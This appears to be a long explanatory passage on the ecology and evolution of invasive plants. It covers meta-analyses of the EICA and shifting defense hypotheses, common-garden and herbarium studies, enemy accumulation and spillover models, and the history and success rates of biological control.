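| Prediction for introduced plants | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker chemical and physical defenses in the leaves | No overall difference |
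| Herbivores grow and survive better on them | No overall difference |
| Herbivores damage them more | No overall difference |
| They grow larger | Yes, when grown without much competition |
| They produce more flowers, seeds or offshoots | No overall difference |
| They withstand competition better | No overall difference, but only five studies |

Felker-Quinn and colleagues also tested whether plants from the two ranges differed in either direction, by treating every difference as positive. All six traits then differed significantly, and the researchers concluded that plants commonly evolve after an introduction. But this test is too easy to pass, because two samples from the same population almost never have exactly the same average. Without minus signs, the differences will average more than zero even if nothing has evolved. If estimates scatter around a true difference of zero with a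 standard deviation of 0.3, their average absolute value is about 0.24. Invasive plants probably do evolve often, but this result adds little evidence that they do.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting effects of specialist and generalist herbivores on resistance evolution*, analyzed 61 studies of 32 species, treating specialist and generalist herbivores separately. In the table, their log ratios are converted into percentages.

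| Introduced plants compared with native-range plants | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Damage by specialists | 29% more | 10% to 52% more |
| Damage by generalists | 28% less | 11% to 41% less |
| Digestibility reducers | 23% less | 3% to 39% less |
| Toxins | 10% more | 6% less to 29% more |
| Physical defenses, such as hairs | 3% more | 13% less to 21% more |

The shifting defense hypothesis predicts the changes in damage and the fall in digestibility reducers. It also predicts a rise in toxins, but there is no clear evidence of one. The differences also appeared only in how much the herbivores ate, not in how well they grew and survived.

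Felker-Quinn's team may have missed the pattern because it had fewer than half as many studies as Zhang's team. Zhang and colleagues think it was because Felker-Quinn's team looked only at how well the herbivores did. That is less likely, because Felker-Quinn's team also analyzed damage to the plants, and separating specialists from generalists did not explain the results. Pooling all herbivores would also hide almost all of the change, because in Zhang's data the increase in damage by specialists nearly equals the decrease in damage by generalists.

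The results also depend on where researchers collect their insects. Specialists from the plant's native range did better on introduced plants than on native-range plants, but specialists from the introduced range did about equally well on both. Eight of the 11 studies of specialists from the introduced range used biological control agents, although Zhang and colleagues found that this did not account for the result. The introduced plants may have begun adapting to the specialists in their new range while losing their adaptation to those in their native range.

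Another meta-analysis, *The EICA is dead?* by Callaway, Lucero and colleagues (2022), supported EICA. It found that plants from introduced ranges suppressed their neighbors more than plants from native ranges did and had weaker resource-intensive defenses. Felker-Quinn's team had left out measurements of the invader's effect on other species and used only measurements of how well the invader withstood competition. The two conclusions about competition are compatible, because an invader can become better at suppressing its neighbors without becoming better at withstanding them.

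The finding about defense is less secure because it comes mainly from the weight of a leaf relative to its area. Thick, dense leaves are harder to eat, but thin ones let a plant grow faster. If selection favored fast growth for reasons unrelated to insects, introduced plants would still have thinner leaves, and an ecologist would record weaker defense. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether a trade-off caused the differences.

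Two meta-analyses from 2024 looked at how the changes depend on time. *Specialist reassociation and residence time modulate the evolution of defense* (Yi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used 367 effect sizes from 70 studies of 35 species. It recorded how long each species had been in its introduced range and whether its specialist herbivores had arrived there, by accident or through biological control. Both factors affected the results, including levels of digestibility reducers and damage by generalists.

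The clearest test of the theory comes from plants that had been in the new range for a long time without meeting their specialist enemies again, because selection had acted on them in one direction for longest. These plants were less resistant to specialists than native populations, about as resistant to generalists, and more tolerant of damage from both. The shifting defense hypothesis correctly predicted the lower resistance to specialists, but not the unchanged resistance to generalists. Averages that include recently introduced plants, or plants whose old enemies have returned, would obscure this pattern.

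Gruntman and Segev, in *Effect of residence time on trait evolution in invasive plants* (2024), asked whether introduced populations keep changing as they age. Earlier hypotheses predicted that growth and competitive ability would decline in older populations as the benefits of a new range wore off, and that defense would increase. Most traits changed with residence time, but only growth changed in a consistent direction, and it increased. Gruntman and Segev suggest that plants in old, dense stands compete mainly with their own species, which favors large individuals. If so, growth could keep increasing whether or not the plants had enemies.

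### Gardens on several continents

Most common gardens stand in one place, but a plant that does well in Kiel may do badly in Texas. EICA predicts that introduced populations should do better where enemies are scarce, and native populations where their old enemies are common. Researchers can test this only by planting in both ranges.

Siemann, DeWalt and colleagues (2016), in *An experimental test of the EICA hypothesis in multiple ranges*, tested whether introduced plants evolve to compete better using the Chinese tallow tree, which has invaded grasslands, wetlands and forests in the southeastern United States. They planted 1,000 seedlings from five American and nine Chinese populations in seven gardens: three in Texas, two in China and two in Hawaii, where the tree has been introduced but has not become invasive. They sprayed half the seedlings with insecticide for three growing seasons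 and let the surrounding vegetation grow, so the trees had to compete with it.

Wherever the two groups differed, the American trees grew larger, including in China. After three years in Texas, the unsprayed American trees were about 20 percent taller and 30 percent heavier than the Chinese trees. In China, they were about 10 percent taller and 20 percent heavier. Spraying did not change the difference between the two groups. If the American trees grew larger because they had given up defenses, insects in China should have eliminated their advantage, at least on unsprayed plants.

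Siemann and colleagues do not conclude that EICA is wrong. Insect outbreaks may be rare but severe, and a three-year experiment could easily miss one that would kill poorly defended trees. The insecticide left root-feeding insects and soil fungi in place. The team harvested the trees before they flowered, so nobody knows which group would have left more offspring. In an earlier garden in Hawaii, where generalist insects ate a lot of the foliage, Chinese trees did better than American ones over 17 years.

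The results also varied so much between gardens that using one garden per country would have been misleading. If Siemann and colleagues had used only one particular garden in China and one in Texas, they might have concluded that the tree grows better in its native range, when the full set of gardens showed the opposite. The American trees' advantage in weight was statistically clear in only one garden, in Texas.

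Giant goldenrod, which like its relative Canada goldenrod is native to North America and invasive in Europe, gave a different result. In *What happens in Europe stays in Europe*, Pal, Maron and colleagues (2020) grew plants from both ranges in Montana and Hungary. Both groups produced five times as much biomass in Hungary as in Montana, but Hungarian plants did better than American ones in Hungary, and the reverse was true in Montana. EICA predicts this pattern, but adaptation to each region's climate would also produce it, because the gardens differed in much besides their insects. In a greenhouse test against 11 native North American species, Pal and colleagues found no difference in competitive ability between plants from the two ranges.

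Testing several weeds at once reduces the risk of choosing a species that happens to fit the hypothesis. Hierro, Eren and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of increased competitive ability may explain dominance of introduced species*, compared native and introduced populations of seven weeds and grew them with seven local species. Only yellow starthistle met all the predictions of one of the hypotheses. Its introduced populations grew faster than native ones, suppressed local plants more, and were better defended against a generalist herbivore, which supports the shifting defense hypothesis more than EICA in its original form. In the other six species, the differences usually favored the introduced populations but did not meet all the predictions. When water was scarce, introduced populations as a group suppressed local plants more than native populations did.

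*Centaurea maculosa*, the knapweed used in the soil experiments, seems to have increased in both growth and defense. In *No evidence for trade offs* (2008), Ridenour and colleagues report that North American plants were better competitors than European ones, inhibited herbivores more strongly, regrew better after attack, and had tougher, hairier leaves. This is hard to explain if a plant divides a fixed budget between growth and defense.

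Other weeds showed no gain in competitive ability. *No evidence of increased competitive ability among three widespread alien weeds* (2023) reports an experiment on three dock species (*Rumex*) from Britain, where they are native, and from New Zealand. Competition cut the plants' weight by as much as half, so the experiment could have revealed a difference in competitive ability, but plants from the two countries did equally well against each other. In a 2004 experiment by Oliver Bossdorf and colleagues, garlic mustard plants from the native range outcompeted introduced ones.

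### Source, chance, climate and size

Native and introduced plants can differ in a common garden for reasons unrelated to enemies. Suppose a species grows 80 centimeters tall in one part of its native range, 100 in another and 120 in a third, and that these differences are inherited. If all the founders came from the third region, introduced plants would be 20 percent taller than the native average without having evolved. In the ragwort experiment, all 16 introduced populations belonged to one of the species' two main chemical types, but only about half of the native populations did, so Joshi and Vrieling also compared the introduced plants with native plants of that type alone.

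Introduced plants can also differ from native ones by chance, because the few founders may happen to be taller or less hairy than the average plant in the native range. Repeated introductions can bring together plants from separate native populations, and their offspring may grow faster than either parent population.

Climate can produce an inherited difference that looks like a response to enemies. A 2009 review by Colautti, Maron and Barrett, cited by Brandenburger, found that introduced plants were larger than native ones on average, but that the difference was no longer significant after accounting for the latitude the plants came from. Felker-Quinn and colleagues cite a study of old plant specimens from New South Wales, in which 70 percent of 23 introduced annual species had changed in height, leaf shape or leaf thickness in about 150 years. Most of those that changed in height had evolved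 to be shorter, probably because short plants lose less water in a dry climate, whereas EICA predicts that introduced plants evolve to be larger.

Brandenburger, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of defense and herbivory in introduced plants*, avoided one of these problems. They studied a South African beach daisy that reached Australia in the 1930s. Genetic markers had traced the Australian plants to a single population at Arniston, on the South African coast. They grew plants from Arniston and four Australian populations in a greenhouse, after raising a parent generation there to remove the effects of the mother plants' environments.

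Compared with plants from Arniston, the Australian plants had 84 percent more hairs under their leaves, 17 percent more ash (minerals that wear down an insect's mouthparts) and 7 percent more alkaloids. But their leaves were also 11 percent less tough, contained fewer phenolics, and had more nitrogen relative to carbon, which makes them better food. Averaging the three increases in defense with the two decreases gave a gain of 0.73 standard deviations. The interval ran from −0.52 to 1.98, which includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so there was no clear overall change. The average also treats hairs and phenolics as interchangeable.

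The team therefore let animals choose between the leaves. Two caterpillars, a snail and a slug showed no preference, and neither did spider mites that happened to infest the greenhouse. All these animals came from Sydney and had probably never met the daisy before, so the trials cannot show whether the Australian plants have lost defenses against South African specialists, a loss that both EICA and the shifting defense hypothesis predict.

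Comparing the Australian daisies with plants from Arniston, their source population, rules out the possibility that the differences come from sampling the wrong part of South Africa. Without the Arniston plants, Brandenburger and colleagues could not have said that the daisy had changed in its 80 or so years in Australia. A small group of founders could still have differed from the rest of the Arniston population by chance, and the extra hairs could be an adaptation to dry or windy beaches.

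Another problem concerns the word "competitive". Measuring a plant's size is easier than making it compete, so many researchers use size as a stand-in. Shelby, Hulme and colleagues (2016), in *No difference in the competitive ability of introduced and native Trifolium provenances*, tested whether that works, using three wild clovers from Spain, Britain and New Zealand. They grew each plant alone and in a pot with a plant of the same species from another country, in soil containing microbes from one of the three countries. They then calculated how strongly the competitor held it back:

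competition intensity = (growth alone − growth with competitor) ÷ growth alone

A value of 0 means that the competitor made no difference, and 0.5 means that it halved the plant's growth.

In soil from the native range, New Zealand plants of one clover grew only about half as fast on their own as plants from the native range, yet they did not compete significantly worse. Across the 12 comparisons, larger differences in growth went with smaller differences in competitive ability. Only one comparison matched EICA's prediction, nine showed no difference, and two went the other way. In one of those two, a New Zealand clover competed better in soil from its native range, where its old soil enemies should have put it at a disadvantage.

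These tests were between plants of the same species, and a clover might still gain against grasses, as loosestrife did against nettles. Shelby and colleagues prefer same-species tests because a competitor of another species may differ in its roots, chemicals and soil microbes, which can obscure the change they want to measure. Same-species tests are a cleaner way to measure whether one population has changed relative to another, while tests against local competitors show whether the change helps an invasion. Testing plants without competitors can mislead about this. Felker-Quinn and colleagues cite a study of 14 introduced species in which plants from the introduced range were larger than those from the native range when grown alone, but not when grown with competitors.

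### Wild parsnip and the return of an old enemy

Few common gardens can show when a difference arose, but dried museum specimens can do so for wild parsnip, a European plant that settlers took to North America. Arthur Zangerl and May Berenbaum measured defensive chemicals in specimens that botanists had collected over many decades, as Brandenburger and colleagues recount. Levels of these chemicals fell after wild parsnip arrived, then rose again once the parsnip webworm, a moth whose caterpillars specialize on the plant, reached North America by accident.

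This sequence is stronger evidence that enemies drive the evolution of defenses than a single comparison between ranges. The initial fall in defenses could have been chance, if the founders happened to be poorly defended. But founders arrive only once, so they cannot explain why defenses rose after the moth arrived. A change in climate could explain the rise only if it happened to coincide with the moth's arrival.

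Wild parsnip does not fit the shifting defense hypothesis neatly. The hypothesis predicts that a plant's toxins should rise after it leaves its specialists behind, and parsnip's main defenses, furanocoumarins, are toxins. But Zhang and colleagues note that these compounds also protect parsnip against a specialist. If a toxin works against specialists, losing them should lower it, as EICA originally predicted. Dried plants also cannot show whether the rise was inherited, since a plant may make more of a toxin simply because caterpillars are eating it.

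Other studies suggest that plants that regain their defenses do less well in other ways. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid evolutionary trade‐offs between resistance to herbivory and tolerance to abiotic stress*, found that an invasive plant became more resistant after its enemies returned, but less tolerant of harsh physical conditions. In common ragweed, the return of specialist insects seems to shift resources toward defense and away from the soil fungi that help feed the plant, according to *Reassociation of specialist herbivores with an invasive plant selects for reduced allocation* (2025).

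If plants can regain defenses so quickly, biological control might gradually stop working. People have released leaf beetles to control purple loosestrife in Canada, and some loosestrife populations have lived with the beetles longer than others. Earlier studies had found that populations exposed to the beetles had traits consistent with rapid evolution of defense. To test whether such evolution was making the beetles less effective, Stastny, Russell‐Mercier and Sargent (2020), in *No evidence that rapid adaptation impedes biological control of an invasive plant*, planted 1,088 seedlings from 17 loosestrife populations in one garden and left them exposed to the beetles for three and a half years. They found no evidence that it was, at the levels of attack that plants face outdoors.

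## How introduced species gain enemies over time

Many introduced species gain enemies over time, which ecologists call enemy accumulation. This usually happens by accident, as when the webworm, an old enemy of wild parsnip, reached North America. Sometimes it is deliberate, as when people released beetles to control purple loosestrife. If enemies accumulate quickly, enemy release may help to explain how an invasion starts but not why the invader is still abundant a century later. Rapid accumulation would also weaken many studies of release because, as Dickie and colleagues point out, ecologists mostly study invaders that have had time to become widespread and do obvious damage.

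### Three routes

An enemy from the native range may arrive after its host, sometimes decades later. Dickie and colleagues call this co-invasion, a term that also covers enemies that arrive with the host. They expect it most often in plants from nearby or well-connected regions and in species that people trade frequently. The Australian insects that appeared on California's eucalypts from 1983 onward are an example. Because such enemies are already adapted to the host, even specialists can attack it immediately.

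Local generalists can also start feeding on a newcomer, perhaps in its first season. In *Parasite spillback*, Kelly, Paterson and colleagues (2009) collected thorough parasite surveys of 40 introduced animal species, from invertebrates to mammals. On average, each had picked up 6.3 parasite species native to its new region, which made up 67 percent of its parasites. At least 38 of the 40 hosts had gained generalists. The average of 6.3 is higher than the four new parasites per species in Torchin's survey, perhaps because Kelly and colleagues counted arthropods and single-celled parasites as well as worms.

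Finally, local enemies can adapt to the introduced species. An insect species that normally dies on an unfamiliar plant can adopt it as a host only if a few individuals survive on it and have offspring that can survive there too. Dickie and colleagues expect introduced plants to gain enemies more readily if they have close native relatives or share traits with native plants.

Introduced species gain different kinds of enemies by these routes. A plant that gains only local generalists may soon lose as much leaf tissue as it did in its native range, yet remain free of its specialist enemies for centuries. Release therefore appears to last longer when ecologists count specialist enemies than when they measure leaf damage.

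### Old arrivals and new ones

Researchers can rarely follow one species for centuries, so most compare species that arrived at different times. In *Are invaders moving targets?*, Hawkes (2007) pooled published measurements of herbivores and pathogens on introduced plants and found that the plants' initial release from both disappeared over time. The decline was nonlinear. According to Xirocostas and colleagues, Hawkes found the strongest release in plants introduced less than 50 years ago, while those introduced 50 to 200 years ago suffered about as much from herbivores as the same species did in their native ranges.

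Hawkes also grew native and introduced species of *Senecio*, the genus that includes ragwort, together in a British garden. Aphids and pathogens attacked the introduced species less. But the amount of release varied more from year to year in species that had been in Britain for over 300 years than in recent arrivals. Measurements from a single season could therefore be especially misleading for long-established species.

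Fungi and viruses seem to accumulate more slowly than the 50-year figure suggests. Among 124 European plant species in North America, Mitchell and colleagues found about six times as many pathogens on those introduced 400 years ago as on those introduced 40 years ago. Suppose that a plant arrives with none of its pathogens, and that each one has a 0.3 percent chance per year of reaching it. After 40 years, 11 percent of them will have arrived (1 − 0.997^40), and after 400 years, 70 percent, which is about six times as many. Half would arrive within about 230 years. This calculation ignores local pathogens, but *Vector transmission within and between native and introduced grass populations*, a conference report on more than 100 European plants in North America, also estimates that release lasts roughly centuries.

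Hawkes's result and the pathogen counts can both be right. Hawkes pooled measures of attack, and a few generalists can damage an introduced plant as much as its enemies did at home, even while few species attack it. The number of pathogen species returns to its level in the native range only as species arrive or adapt one by one.

Soil enemies seem to accumulate too. Diez, Dickie and colleagues tested introduced plants in New Zealand for negative feedback, in which a plant makes the soil worse for its own kind (*Negative soil feedbacks accumulate over time for non-native plant species*). The effect was stronger in species that had established longer ago and in more widespread species. It was weaker in species that grew densely where they occurred, the opposite of what one might expect if dense growth led to more enemies. Perhaps plants grow densely only where they gather few soil enemies,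 which would make weak feedback a cause of their abundance.

By contrast, Xirocostas and colleagues found no statistically significant link between residence time and escape from herbivores in their survey of European plants in Australia. Residence time accounted for about 15 percent of the variation among their 16 species, too little to be significant in so small a sample. They dated each plant's arrival by its earliest known occurrence in Australia, which ignores later introductions that might have brought more enemies. They also suggest that a real effect might be irregular, because a recent arrival in a disturbed place full of other introduced species may meet suitable herbivores sooner than an old arrival in a stable habitat with few plant species. Carpenter and Cappuccino also found no effect of time on leaf damage in their Ottawa survey.

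It is risky to infer change within a species from differences between species, as all these comparisons do. Plants introduced in 1650 may have come in soil or ballast and those introduced in 1980 as clean seed, in which case the older group had more enemies from the start. Botanists have also had longer to record diseases on the older group, and its members have usually spread further. Any of these differences could make the number of recorded enemies increase with residence time even if no species had gained an enemy since it arrived.

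### Pressed leaves from New York

Dried specimens avoid much of this problem because they record the same species at different times. Engel, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of non-native trees on galling and herbivory*, used images of tree specimens collected in New York City between 1883 and 2014. They paired native and introduced species of the same genus and looked for chewed leaves, which are mostly caused by generalists, and galls, which are caused by specialists, including some wasps, midges and mites.

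To measure chewing, the researchers chose ten specimens of each species at random and estimated what share of ten leaves on each specimen had been eaten. They had to drop the cherries because botanists had collected most of the native black cherries in spring, before insects had had much time to feed, and most of the introduced cherries in late summer or autumn. That left one pair each of maples, oaks and lindens.

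Damage on the introduced trees rose by 0.017 percentage points a year, or about 2.2 points over the 131 years. On the native trees it fell by 0.024 points a year, or about 3.1 points. The difference between the two trends was only just significant (p = 0.048), as might be expected with 60 specimens. Engel and colleagues also compared the average damage on introduced and native trees in successive 40-year periods, and found that the gap had almost closed since 2000.

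Generalist insects therefore seem to have begun feeding on the introduced trees, but falling damage on native trees accounted for more than half of the narrowing gap. If insects are becoming scarcer in the city, damage on the two groups could converge without introduced trees gaining many enemies. An earlier herbarium study found that damage on native plants in America had risen for more than a century, except in urban areas. Changes in what botanists collected are a less likely explanation. If early collectors had avoided chewed leaves, damage should appear to rise on both groups, but it fell on native trees.

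Galls, however, became more common on native trees, by about 3 percent a year, but stayed near zero on introduced trees. Engel and colleagues examined every leaf on 392 specimens, 261 native and 131 introduced. They found galls on 22 native specimens and on one introduced specimen, a littleleaf linden from 2009. At the native rate, about 11 of the introduced specimens would have had galls.

Living trees show the same contrast. In Green-Wood Cemetery in Brooklyn, native and introduced trees grow close together on similar soils. In 2024, insects had eaten slightly more of the native species in all four genera, but the difference was statistically clear only among the oaks. Surveyors found 14 species of gall-makers on the native trees and none on the introduced oaks, which include the English oak, a species that came to North America in the 1600s. Volunteers across Brooklyn photographed 700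 galls on trees that could be identified as native or introduced, and 689 of them were on natives, but nobody corrected that count for how many trees of each kind the borough has.

J. B. Gillett's proposal that any very abundant species will eventually acquire specialists may still be right. Most of these introduced trees are planted ornamentals, and of the paired species only the Norway maple is invasive in the area, so a gall wasp that could live on English oak would find its hosts scattered among many other trees. But the lack of a detectable gall-maker after four centuries suggests that specialists can take far longer to adapt than the 50 years in which generalist damage may recover.

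Engel and colleagues cite two European studies of other collections, with different timing. In a Norwegian study covering 195 years, leaf damage on related native and introduced plants was similar and did not change. In the other study, damage on native and introduced woody plants took about 180 years to become equal.

### What accumulation does to the invader

Increased leaf damage will slow an invasion only if it reduces the plant's performance. Sheppard and colleagues examined plant performance directly in *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (2026), the synthesis of 240 experiments that found competition from native plants to be the main obstacle to invasion. Resistance to introduced plants fell at first and rose again only after about 200 years of residence, whereas enemy accumulation alone would predict a steady rise.

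Evidence on how resistance changes with time is scarce, so Sheppard and colleagues supplemented it with a causal network, a diagram of which processes affect which others, and an accompanying mathematical model. A much simpler calculation shows how resistance can fall and then rise, since resistance from competitors and resistance from enemies need not change in the same direction. Suppose that competition reduces a newly arrived plant's growth by 40 percent and that this reduction halves every century, while enemies cause no reduction at first but add 7 percentage points each century. The total reduction is 40 percent on arrival, 27 percent after 100 years and 24 percent after 200, before rising to 26 percent after 300 years and about 30 percent after 400.

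These figures are invented, but both trends are plausible. Introduced plants tend to evolve larger size the longer they have been present, which should make native competitors less of an obstacle, and they accumulate enemies over the same period. The early fall could also occur because the species that coped worst with their new neighbors died out and are missing from experiments on old arrivals. The rise after 200 years must be based on plants introduced before about 1825, which probably differ from later arrivals in many ways besides age.

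In the experiments that tested introduced and native species side by side, Sheppard and colleagues found no difference in how strongly the local community resisted them. Introduced plants thus seem to have no general advantage or disadvantage in this respect, but some still become dominant.

One explanation comes from a New Zealand experiment with 160 small grassland communities, in which introduced plants dominated despite carrying more herbivores than native ones. In *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities*, Warwick Allen and colleagues describe how they enclosed each community in a mesh cage and added the same mixture of herbivores to half of the cages. The other half had no herbivores, so the researchers could measure how much the herbivores harmed the plants as well as where they fed.

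Introduced plants had 30 percent less biomass with herbivores than without, while the biomass of native plants did not change. The enemy release hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite, yet introduced plants still made up most of the biomass. Allen and colleagues attribute this dominance to fast growth. For example, if introduced plants would weigh 300 grams without herbivores and native plants weigh 100 grams, a 30 percent loss leaves the introduced plants with 210 grams and lowers their share only from 75 to 68 percent.

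The experiment lasted one year, so it measured how a full set of herbivores affects introduced plants, but not how that set builds up over time. Of the 20 herbivore species, 13 were themselves introduced to New Zealand, and some may be enemies from the plants' native ranges that arrived after the plants did. The herbivores harmed the plants, and a 30 percent loss might matter much more in a poorer habitat, where plants replace lost leaves slowly.

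### Enemies that pass to native species

Herbivores and parasites that multiply on an abundant invader may spread to nearby native species. Kelly and colleagues distinguish two cases by where the enemy came from. In spillover, the invader brings a foreign parasite that infects native hosts. In spillback, the invader picks up a native parasite, which then becomes more common in its original hosts because it can also multiply in the invader. Dickie and colleagues use "spillover" for both, which is useful when the enemy's origin is unknown.

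An introduced species can pass on a parasite it has gained only if the parasite can reproduce in it. Otherwise, the parasites that enter the new host leave no offspring, and infections in the native hosts may decline, which ecologists call a dilution effect. Some introduced hosts are better for a parasite than its original ones. In Lake Moreno in Argentina, introduced rainbow and brook trout make up 2.9 percent of the fish but account for almost a quarter of the eggs of a native intestinal worm, because more of the worms mature in them. That is roughly ten times as many eggs per fish as in the native species.

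Evidence that spillback reduces native populations is harder to find. Kelly and colleagues cite an experiment with Californian grasses in which virus infections in a native grass more than doubled when it grew alongside introduced grasses. Aphids, which carry the viruses, preferred the introduced grasses and bred faster on them. But the origin of the viruses was unclear, and the researchers did not measure whether native grass populations shrank.

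In Californian vineyards, a native insect, the grape leafhopper, declined after the variegated leafhopper invaded. A tiny wasp that kills leafhopper eggs attacked both species but preferred the native one, and it killed a larger proportion of the native's eggs where the invader made up more of the leafhoppers. About half of the wasps came from the invader's eggs only once the invader made up about 85 percent of the leafhoppers, so it strongly affected wasp numbers only after it became dominant. The study was observational, and the two leafhoppers may also have competed for vines.

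Dickie and colleagues use a Lotka–Volterra model, the standard description of how populations of hosts and their enemies change together, to show how little spillover requires. It involves a native plant, an invader and an enemy that attacks both. Let N, I and P be their numbers, r the growth rate of each plant when it is scarce, and K the number of each that the habitat could support without enemies. One common form of the model is:

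change in N = r_N × N × (1 − N/K_N) − a × N × P

change in I = r_I × I × (1 − I/K_I) − a × I × P

change in P = e × a × (N + I) × P − d × P

Here a is the rate at which each enemy attacks plants, e is the number of new enemies each successful attack produces, and d is the enemies' death rate. The two plants do not compete, because neither plant's number appears in the other's equation. They affect each other only through P.

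In the last equation, enemies increase when N + I is above d/(e × a) and decrease when it is below, so the total number of plants settles at that value, whichever species they belong to. Suppose the value is 400, the native grows slowly but could become very abundant (r = 0.2 per year, K = 1,000), and the invader grows fast but needs more room (r = 0.8, K = 500). Setting all three changes to zero gives the numbers in the table.

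| Situation | Native plants | Invasive plants | Losses to enemies, per plant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enemies | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Enemies, before the invader arrives | 400 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Enemies, after the invader arrives | 22 | 378 | 0.20 |

Before the invasion, the native population is 400 plants, with its enemies present. The invader then feeds a larger enemy population, and losses per plant rise from 0.12 to almost 0.20 a year. The invader can easily replace these losses, but the native's growth rate is only 0.2 even when it has the habitat to itself, so its population falls by about 94 percent. If the invader's growth rate were 1.2 instead of 0.8, it would support enough enemies to eliminate the native. An ecologist who surveyed the site would find both species attacked at the same rate per plant, and might conclude that enemies had not contributed to the native's decline.

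Dickie and colleagues call such enemies "hidden allies" of the invader, but in this model they help it only if the two plants compete. Without competition, the invader has 378 plants with enemies and 500 without. If each native plant takes up as much of the invader's room as 0.4 of an invasive plant, 1,000 native plants leave room for only 100 invaders when there are no enemies. With enemies, the native falls to about 35 plants and the invader rises to about 366. The invader becomes more abundant, as it would under enemy release, although it has escaped no enemies.

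Allen and colleagues looked for such an effect in their grassland cages and did not find it. Many herbivores fed on both introduced and native plants, but native biomass was no lower where herbivores were present. The researchers concluded that generalist invertebrate herbivores are unlikely to contribute significantly to plant invasions, directly or indirectly. Allen, Dickie and Lauren Waller worked on both that experiment and the later model, so the case for hidden allies depends heavily on evidence from elsewhere. One year may have been too short for herbivore numbers to respond to the extra food. Enemies in the soil may also behave differently. Dickie and colleagues cite work by Waller and others in which accumulated enemies can harm introduced plants grown alone, but have a neutral or even positive net effect when those plants compete with natives.

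Dickie and colleagues expect spillover from only some invaders. A scarce or slow-growing invader feeds too few enemies to change their numbers. An invasive plant will share fewer enemies with native plants if it grows or comes into leaf at a different time or place, and more if it has close native relatives.

If an invader succeeds through release, because it has few enemies, its advantage over native plants should shrink as enemies accumulate over time, but the advantage should grow if the invader succeeds through spillover, by surviving enemies that harm its neighbors more. Ecologists could test these predictions by removing enemies from native and introduced plants together at sites that the same invader reached at different dates.

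## Biological control as a test that puts the enemies back

Classical biological control reverses an exclusion experiment by adding an enemy where the pest has been living without it. According to Li and colleagues, the enemy release hypothesis is the practice's theoretical foundation, and ecologists have often cited biological control's successes as evidence for the hypothesis. The releases also work on a much larger scale than cage experiments, since a successful insect can spread across a continent and stay there for a century.

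### From survey to release

Researchers first work out where the pest came from, then search that region for species that attack it. They send promising candidates, which practitioners call agents, to a quarantine laboratory and normally rear at least one generation there to keep diseases and parasites that traveled with the agents from escaping. The agents therefore start out in the new region without some of their own enemies, which affects what researchers can conclude from a success.

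Researchers then test which other species the agent attacks. For weeds, they usually follow a method that A. J. Wapshere described in 1974. They test the weed's closest relatives first and work outward to more distant plants, adding crops and other valued species. In the strictest tests, the insects get a single plant species and must eat it or starve. In others, they can choose among several. Caged insects sometimes accept plants they ignore outdoors, so researchers also check what the agent eats in its native range.

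Three beetles that researchers wanted to release against two invasive nightshades in South Africa also developed on eggplant in the laboratory. Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019) explain in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* that an important argument for releasing them was that nobody had ever recorded them as eggplant pests in their native range. One of the three now damages its target heavily across South Africa, and the only known attack on eggplant was in one private patch.

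If regulators approve, people release the agent and measure whether it establishes, meaning that its population persists without further releases, and how much impact it has on the pest. *Biological Control of Weeds*, the standard weed catalogue, now online at iBiocontrol, grades impact on a scale from none to heavy. "Medium" means that land managers need other methods less, "heavy" that they hardly need them at all, and "variable" that the impact is heavy in some parts of a country and low in others. These grades depend partly on the judgment of the people who ran the programs. It would be better to compare sites with and without the agent, or to use cages to keep it out at some sites, but most programs aim to remove a pest and have little reason to leave parts of the country untreated.

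### Scale insects, prickly pears and cassava

The cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, reached California around 1868, and by the 1880s it was ruining citrus orchards. In 1888 the US Department of Agriculture sent the entomologist Albert Koebele to Australia, where the scale was scarce. He shipped back 129 vedalia beetles, small ladybirds that eat the scale, and his colleagues released them on an infested orange tree under a tent in Los Angeles. By June 1889 the department had given growers more than 10,000 of their descendants, and within about a year the scale was no longer a serious pest. Orange shipments from Los Angeles County rose from 700 to 2,000 railway carloads in one year.

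One season's recovery could have had other causes, but in the 1940s growers unintentionally reversed the experiment. They sprayed DDT against other pests, which killed the beetles, and the scale returned. *Role of Biological Control in Management of Invasive Exotic Arthropod Pests* (Muniappan, Subaharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the beetle also provides excellent control in India alongside local enemies, although a parasitic fly released there against the same scale never established.

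By 1925, prickly pear cacti from the Americas covered about 24 million hectares of Australia, and on roughly half of that land they grew too densely for farmers to use it. That year entomologists imported fewer than 3,000 eggs of *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the pads. They bred the moth and distributed more than two billion eggs over the next few years, and by 1933 most of the dense stands had collapsed.

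The cassava mealybug, a South American insect, reached central Africa in the early 1970s and destroyed up to 80 percent of the crop in some fields. Entomologists searched South America for several years before they found the mealybug in Paraguay in 1981, along with a parasitoid wasp that attacks it, *Anagyrus lopezi*. They released the wasp in Nigeria the same year, and by about 1990 it lived in some 25 African countries. Researchers found several times as many mealybugs on cassava shoots in closed sleeves, which kept the wasps out, as on shoots in open sleeves. An economist later estimated that the program returned 149 dollars for every dollar spent. After the mealybug turned up in India in 2020, researchers there imported the wasp from Benin in 2021, released it in 2022 and, according to Muniappan and colleagues, brought the pest under control.

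### How often it works

These programs are famous because they went so well. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) covers all 1,555 deliberate releases against weeds through 2012, which involved 468 agent species, 175 target weeds and 90 countries. *Traits of insect herbivores and target weeds* (Panta, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2024) updates the results to the end of 2021 but leaves out fungi and nematodes. For insects released against insect pests, the main source is BIOCAT, a database that the research organization CABI maintains. Van Lenteren and Bueno (2026) used it for Latin America and the Caribbean in *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, but they warn that it is unreliable for the last decade or two.

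| Targets and region | Introductions | Agent established | Strong control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds worldwide, releases to 2012 (Schwarzländer and colleagues) | 1,555 | 63% | 15% |
| Weeds worldwide, insect and mite agents only (Panta and colleagues) | 1,457 | 66% | 14% |
| Insect pests worldwide, to 2010 (BIOCAT) | 6,158 | 33% | 10% |
| Insect pests in Latin America and the Caribbean (van Lenteren and Bueno) | 387 species | 33% | 15% |

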